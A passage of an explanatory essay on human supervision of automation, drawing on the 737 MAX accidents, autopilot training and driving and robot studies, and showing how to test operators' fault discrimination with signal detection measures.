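He did not tell the engineers about the column shaking or the cutout switches. They tested and cleaned the parts connected with the faults he did report, and released the aircraft for its last flight. KNKT's account shows how a crew that copes with a surprise can leave the next crew to face it.

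The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, had more information. After the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration had told crews in an emergency directive to move the switches to cutout and leave them there. According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian crew did move them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the crew confirmed that manual trim was not working. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and by then knowing the procedure was not enough to recover the aircraft.

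Boeing had also misjudged how pilots would behave. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* cites press reports that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, while both Lion Air crews took about eight. Boeing also reasoned that pulling back on the column would be enough. In a simulator test after the accident, the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter. Boeing's earlier simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not experience the shaking or warning messages.

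A formal check during design could have found the column mismatch, but it would not have shown how slowly a frightened crew would respond with several warnings active at once. Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, so they already knew where to look.

They suggest making the mismatch visible with a clear mode display, an alert or education. Boeing changed MCAS itself as well as the training. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't overcome it with the column. The last change means the pilot's instinctive response works again, whether or not the pilot knows what MCAS is.

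### Teaching what the automation will do

Designers cannot remove every awkward rule, so operators need to learn the rest. Sherry and colleagues built a computer tutor to teach pilots these rules, basing it on the autopilot's own software so that it would be accurate even in unusual conditions. The pilot works with a copy of the autopilot panel and flight display. In one exercise, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to climb to 6,000. The pilot has to work out that the right action is to dial in 6,000 and pull the knob, then predict which mode label will appear and what the autopilot will do. The tutor corrects mistakes immediately.

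At first, the tutor labels each control with what it will do at that moment and marks where the aircraft will begin to level off. It gradually removes these aids as the pilot improves, because the real cockpit does not have them. This is a sensible way to teach, but it also suggests adding the aids to the cockpit, since pilots who need a label to learn what a wheel does may well need it again at the end of a long flight.

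*Autopilot Tutor* reports no measured gain. Sherry and colleagues planned to compare airline pilots who used the tutor with pilots who studied the usual manuals, testing whether each group could choose the right actions and predict the autopilot's behaviour. That would be a good test of the tutor, particularly if it included situations that neither group had practised.

Evidence from training for airborne interval management is similarly limited. In *Participant Training for a Flight Test Evaluation of Interval Management*, Roper, Baxley and colleagues (2018) describe the course for pilots in the NASA flight test, which covered both the concepts and the crew procedures. They judged the training successful and suggested improvements for airlines. But the course aimed to prepare pilots to carry out the flight test, so its success doesn't show that they could explain an odd speed command. Mohrmann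 and Field tested their sensemaking training in a simulator, but found no firm evidence that it improved performance.

The case for better training therefore rests mostly on the mistakes pilots make without it. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed 234 surprises that American airline crews had reported to a safety database in 2012. In 64 per cent of them, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Two-thirds of the 213 surprises with an identifiable trigger involved a pilot's error in operating the automation.

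Of the 140 pilot errors, 73 happened while the crew were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction, and others while they were coping with an equipment problem. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that training could prevent two-thirds of surprises. Trippe and Mauro recommend better displays and fewer awkward instructions as well as training. The reports were voluntary, so they cannot show how common each kind of surprise is.

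### Procedures or understanding

Trippe and Mauro want pilots to understand each mode well enough to anticipate what it will do, instead of relying on "a small set of canned procedures". In the autopilot example, an airline could teach pilots never to turn the wheel within 1,500 feet of the set altitude. This is easy to remember and works for climbs of up to about 3,200 feet a minute. But at 4,000 feet a minute, levelling off begins 2,300 feet below the set altitude, so a pilot who follows the procedure exactly can still cancel the level-off. A pilot who knows that turning the wheel cancels a level-off, and that levelling off begins earlier in a faster climb, has a better chance of avoiding this.

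Procedures have an advantage when time is short, though, because they can work without a correct diagnosis. The captain on the flight from Denpasar could stop the trim motor without knowing about MCAS, but he still had to recognise which procedure to use. The NTSB warns that several simultaneous alerts make this harder, and the crew of flight 610 never identified the right procedure.

Crews do not always need to switch the automation off, although that is the obvious general procedure. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, crews who had been using automation returned to manual control 45 per cent of the time and used some form of automation to recover in the other 55 per cent. A reasonable course would teach a few simple procedures for making the situation safe, and use the rest of the time to practise predicting what each mode will do. Pilots need regular practice to remember both the procedures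 and how the modes behave.

Training is a poor substitute for redesign when the operator cannot see a difference that matters, as with the Therac-25. The same is true when the operator would have to override a strong habit within seconds, as on the 737 MAX, where pulling back on the control column had always stopped a runaway trim motor. Training also works poorly for rare conditions, because operators forget what they do not use. Redesign costs money once, while an airline has to keep training new pilots and refreshing the others. Some airlines avoid this cost by teaching only limited use of a complicated function or telling pilots not to use it. Sherry and colleagues mention this as a common response to complexity, and it suggests that the function was not worth having in that form.

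Training makes more sense when the rule is useful, the display shows which mode is active, and the operator has time to think. The mismatches left over from the formal check make good exercises. For the simplified autopilot, the instructor could ask, "You are passing 9,500 feet on the way to 10,000, and you turn the wheel to slow the climb. What happens at 10,000 feet?" Asking pilots such questions before the course, just after it and again six months later would show how much they had learned and retained.

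## Testing whether operators can tell sound behaviour from faulty

If operators intervene less after a redesign or new training, they may have got better at recognising faults or just become more reluctant to step in. The difference shows only when the automation fails, so the designer has to test operators on both faulty and sound behaviour.

### Setting up the test

The test consists of encounters, short episodes in which the automation does something and the operator either intervenes or leaves it alone. In most encounters the automation's behaviour should be sound, and in many of these it should also be puzzling. The control-law review and the elicitation procedure will supply examples. The remaining encounters should be real faults that begin in the same way as the puzzling sound behaviour. For example, if a car brakes for stopped traffic beyond a bend, the matching fault is braking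 for a road sign at a similar bend. Without this matching, operators may learn that faults happen on certain roads or in certain weather, and score well without understanding the automation.

The designer also has to know what the automation would have done if the operator had left it alone. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to find out. The researchers asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four sets of tunnels, and to give it a new point to drive to if they thought it was in trouble. The simulation stopped as soon as someone intervened. The researchers then ran it forward and compared the area the robot explored after the intervention to the area it would have explored alone. In one of the four sets of tunnels, the robot did better alone.

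Each operator should meet the encounters in a different order, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one kind. Faults should be rare, and operators shouldn't know how many to expect. The instructions and any rewards must be the same for the old design and the new one, because, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, people adjust how much evidence they need before responding according to the payoffs.

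For each encounter, the designer records whether the operator intervened and how much time was left to prevent the accident. Recognising a fault too late to prevent the accident counts as missing it. The designer asks operators what the automation will do next, and how sure they are, in a separate set of encounters, because these questions can alert them.

Operators' confidence is worth recording because it can be badly wrong. In the tunnel study, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and those with intermediate experience at 4.2. Yet the robot did not explore a significantly larger area after novices intervened than it did alone. Only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings, so the averages are rough.

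### Separating discrimination from reluctance

Designers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well operators tell faulty behaviour from sound and how readily they intervene. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, explains the basic idea. Each encounter gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty encounters usually give more than sound ones, but the ranges overlap. The operator intervenes when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion.

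Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty and sound encounters, measured in standard deviations. A second number, *c*, describes the criterion:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The hit rate is the share of faulty encounters in which the operator intervenes, and the false positive rate is the share of sound encounters in which the operator does so. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to intervene.

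Suppose operators go through 40 faulty and 160 sound encounters with the old design, and the same number with a new one.

| | Before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interventions, out of 40 faults | 36 | 28 |
| Misses | 4 | 12 |
| Unnecessary interventions, out of 160 sound encounters | 32 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 164 (82%) | 180 (90%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.17 |
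| Criterion, *c* | −0.22 | 0.56 |

After the redesign, operators are more reluctant to act but hardly any better at recognising a fault. Unnecessary interventions fall by three quarters and operators make more correct decisions overall, but misses triple and d′ barely changes. Telling operators to wait a little longer might have had the same effect as the redesign. If they had still caught 36 faults while making only 8 unnecessary interventions, d′ would have risen to 2.9.

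Forty faults are too few to estimate the change in d′ precisely. If the encounters are independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.8, so discrimination could have improved or worsened considerably. The change in *c* is much clearer, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.2.

Making operators more reluctant to intervene can still be an improvement. If an unnecessary intervention counts as one unit of harm and a miss as fifty, the old design does 232 units of harm over these 200 encounters and the new one does 608. But a fifth of the encounters in the test were faulty, far more than most operators would meet at work. If the hit and false positive rates stayed the same in service, the new design would do less harm whenever fewer than about 1.5 per cent of encounters were faulty. The rates would probably change, though, because people miss more faults when faults are rare.

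The formulas cannot be used if there are no misses or no unnecessary interventions, because z is then infinite. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses the usual remedy, a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of interventions and 1 to the number of encounters before each rate is calculated. The simple formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally in sound and faulty encounters. Designers can check this by having operators rate how sure they are that something is wrong, then calculating the rates at several levels of certainty.

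### Why trust ratings cannot replace the test

Operators might well report more trust whether they have become better at telling sound behaviour from faulty or just more reluctant to intervene. Unnecessary interventions can also fall without a significant rise in trust, as they did in the 2018 robot experiment.

Trust also changes quickly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people drive a simulated automated car on a motorway and rate their trust eight times during each 15-minute drive. Early or late in the last drive, the car swerved well into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately, then recovered fully as the car drove normally. A single rating at the end could have missed the effect of an early fault.

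Trust ratings do carry some information. In heavy rain, with the car drifting slightly towards the lane marking, the same drivers trusted it less, watched the road more and took over more often. Ebinger and colleagues call this an appropriate response to risk. But the car would have stayed in its lane, so the takeovers were unnecessary, and lower trust was associated with more of them. Ebinger and colleagues also found that earlier driving studies disagreed on whether trust correlates with how closely people watch.

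A display can raise trust without being the best for detecting faults. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulator. In a silent failure, the car fails to deal with a hazard and gives no warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, and others saw both or neither. The only clue on the display was a missing box or a path running through a pedestrian.

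Drivers trusted the car more if they could see its path, with or without the boxes. But those who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation highest, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over in time. A designer choosing by trust would have picked the display that combined the path and the boxes, although drivers reported significantly less awareness with it than with the boxes alone. However, awareness was also self-rated, and drivers rated it after each event, when they already knew the outcome.

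Wang and colleagues rightly classed takeovers outside the failures as errors, but they analysed only whether drivers took over during the failures and how early. Their analysis therefore can't show whether a display helped drivers recognise faults or just made them readier to take over.

### Three experiments with failures

Operators who have only watched a task often do worse when they have to take it over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment with 30 people on a simulated control task. The researchers varied how the person and the computer divided the work of watching the displays, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out.

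Automating the execution of a choice helped performance most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, people who had not been doing the task themselves recovered less well. A test without failures would have favoured this arrangement because it would have missed the poorer recovery. Automating the choice itself lowered workload and improved awareness but hardly improved performance, which is another reason to measure performance directly.

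Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, tested both a failure to act and a wrong action. Their 48 drivers used a simulator in which obstacles entered the lane about a second ahead of the car, and the automation swerved round them. One group could easily override the steering. Another had to overcome a motor about three times stronger. For a third group, turning the wheel had no effect while the automation was steering.

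The researchers told drivers that the automation would always help, and it did so eight times. In the last trial, it failed to respond to an obstacle for half of each group and, for the other half, steered into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear.

| Steering | Collisions when the automation worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it steered into oncoming traffic |
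|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to override | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hard to override | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The middle column rises steadily, but with only eight drivers in each group the differences were not significant, while those in the other two columns were. When the automation worked, drivers hit obstacles only when they could affect the steering, so the 35 collisions illustrate the harm unnecessary interventions can do.

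If these rates are right and all collisions are equally serious, the harder steering leads to fewer collisions than the easier steering unless more than about a quarter of swerves are false. This threshold is rough because each collision rate for false swerves comes from eight drivers.

Drivers with the harder steering said they recognised the false swerve but could not overpower the motor in time. A collision can therefore mean either that the driver did not recognise the fault or that they recognised it but could not recover. To tell which happened, a designer should also record when the driver first pushes against the automation.

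In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had twenty-four drivers overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each automated trial included one silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected them. In four of these trials, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other four, the automation gave way completely when the driver pushed hard enough, then took over again about a second after the driver stopped.

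Drivers reacted faster and came less close to a collision when they shared the steering continuously. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control (standardised slope of 0.24, *p* = 0.01), although the researchers had expected the opposite.

The researchers consider two explanations. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent, or drivers who reacted late may have had to make larger corrections, which made them feel more in control. The researchers doubt the complacency explanation because shared steering produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But their statistical model already accounted for the type of steering, so complacency could still explain the differences within each type.

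The result may also be due to chance. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between behaviour and ratings, and this one would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Even so, it is a reason for caution about using a driver's feeling of control as evidence that they will react quickly.

Drivers had good reason to expect a failure, because every automated trial contained one and they had been told that the system might cause collisions. The researchers counted all takeovers in a trial together, whether or not they were needed, so the results do not give a d′.

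### How far the results apply to real work

A test with frequent faults makes operators look better at spotting them than they are. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7 per cent of the targets they were searching for when half the trials contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in breast screening, where clinicians missed cancers when prevalence was 1 per cent that they found when it was 50 per cent.

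Much of this seems to be reluctance to report a threat. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when threats are rare, people searching baggage X-rays find a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. They also look at fewer objects, so reluctance is not the whole explanation. These studies used still images, so the exact percentages may not apply to supervising a machine, but the direction of the effect probably does.

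Testing at realistic fault rates takes many encounters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a designer would need 4,000 encounters to get 40 faults.

A reasonable compromise is to split the test in two. Each operator first supervises a long run of sound behaviour, some of it puzzling, with a single fault near the end. This gives a realistic measure of misses. The operator then goes through a shorter series in which perhaps a fifth of the encounters are faulty, enough to estimate d′. The long run has to come first, because operators who have just seen several faults will expect more.

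Practice and feedback can also distort the results. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at those failures. It is better to use several kinds of fault and hold at least one back until the end. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to improve searches for rare targets. The only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. A test that tells operators after each encounter whether they were right may therefore change how readily they act.

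Most of these experiments were short. The drivers in George and colleagues' study spent about 14 minutes on the main trials, too little time to develop the habits of someone who has supervised the same machine for months. Most were students or academics. Jiang and colleagues found that novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to recover. Even so, one experienced operator admitted stepping in too soon, saying the robot would probably have recovered "if I had been more patient."

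Testing only students could therefore exaggerate how often professionals will intervene unnecessarily. The size of the difference is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues had only five experienced operators. They also appear to have treated the 108 missions as independent, although each person did four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

### Evidence from remote supervision

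Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants to help the vehicles, and some of the assistants' mistakes have become public. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its stop signs out. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt in a collision.

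The automation was right to stop, but a human assistant overruled it when answering a question. Although the assistant had not chosen to step in, the result was like that of an unnecessary intervention. The companies had told US Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office thinks this case casts doubt on that claim.

We cannot tell from one case how often such mistakes happen. When Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how frequently remote staff intervened, all seven refused to say. To calculate d′, the companies would also have to review recordings of a sample of decisions, including occasions when staff did not intervene, and establish the right decision in each case.

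*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) measures remote drivers' performance using safety-driver interventions and the harsh driving events that may precede them. This is useful on real roads, where nobody can let a dangerous situation play out. But safety drivers can intervene unnecessarily, so it would be sensible to check their interventions by replaying them in a simulator.

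The test should also use as many vehicles as the operator will have at work, because an operator who can tell sound behaviour from faulty with one vehicle may not be able to with four. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which presents a system for guiding one to four automated vehicles through road works, notes that researchers have hardly studied how many requests one operator can handle.

### Accepting or rejecting a design

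The designer should set the limits before seeing any results, because a few extra misses are easy to excuse afterwards.

| Measure | Accept the design if | Reject it if |
|---|---|---|
| Misses after a long sound run | The upper confidence limit is below the agreed maximum | Misses exceed the maximum, or rise clearly above those with the old design |
| Discrimination | d′ rises, and the confidence interval for the change is above zero | d′ falls clearly |
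| Unnecessary interventions | They fall on the same sound encounters | They fall only because operators have become more reluctant, and misses rise |
| Timing | Nearly all needed interventions come early enough to work | Operators recognise faults but cannot recover in time |
| Predictions | More are right, and fewer are confidently wrong | Operators become more confident without becoming more accurate |
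| Trust and preference | The other measures are satisfactory | They are the only measures that improve |

A result between these limits needs more testing. For example, a design that gives operators more time to recover may still be worth having even if d′ doesn't change.

The limit on misses usually decides how large the test must be. To be 95 per cent confident that operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of faults, the designer needs a test in which they catch all 59 of 59 faults. If each operator sees only one fault, after a long run of sound behaviour, the test needs 59 operators. A designer who can find only 20 operators, none of whom misses the fault, should claim only that the miss rate is below 14 per cent, at the same confidence, and should keep other protection against the fault, such as an independent emergency brake.

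By these criteria, the redesign in the worked example fails, because misses triple with no clear gain in discrimination. If the designer believes operators were intervening too readily, it would be easier to keep the old design, change the instructions and rerun the test.
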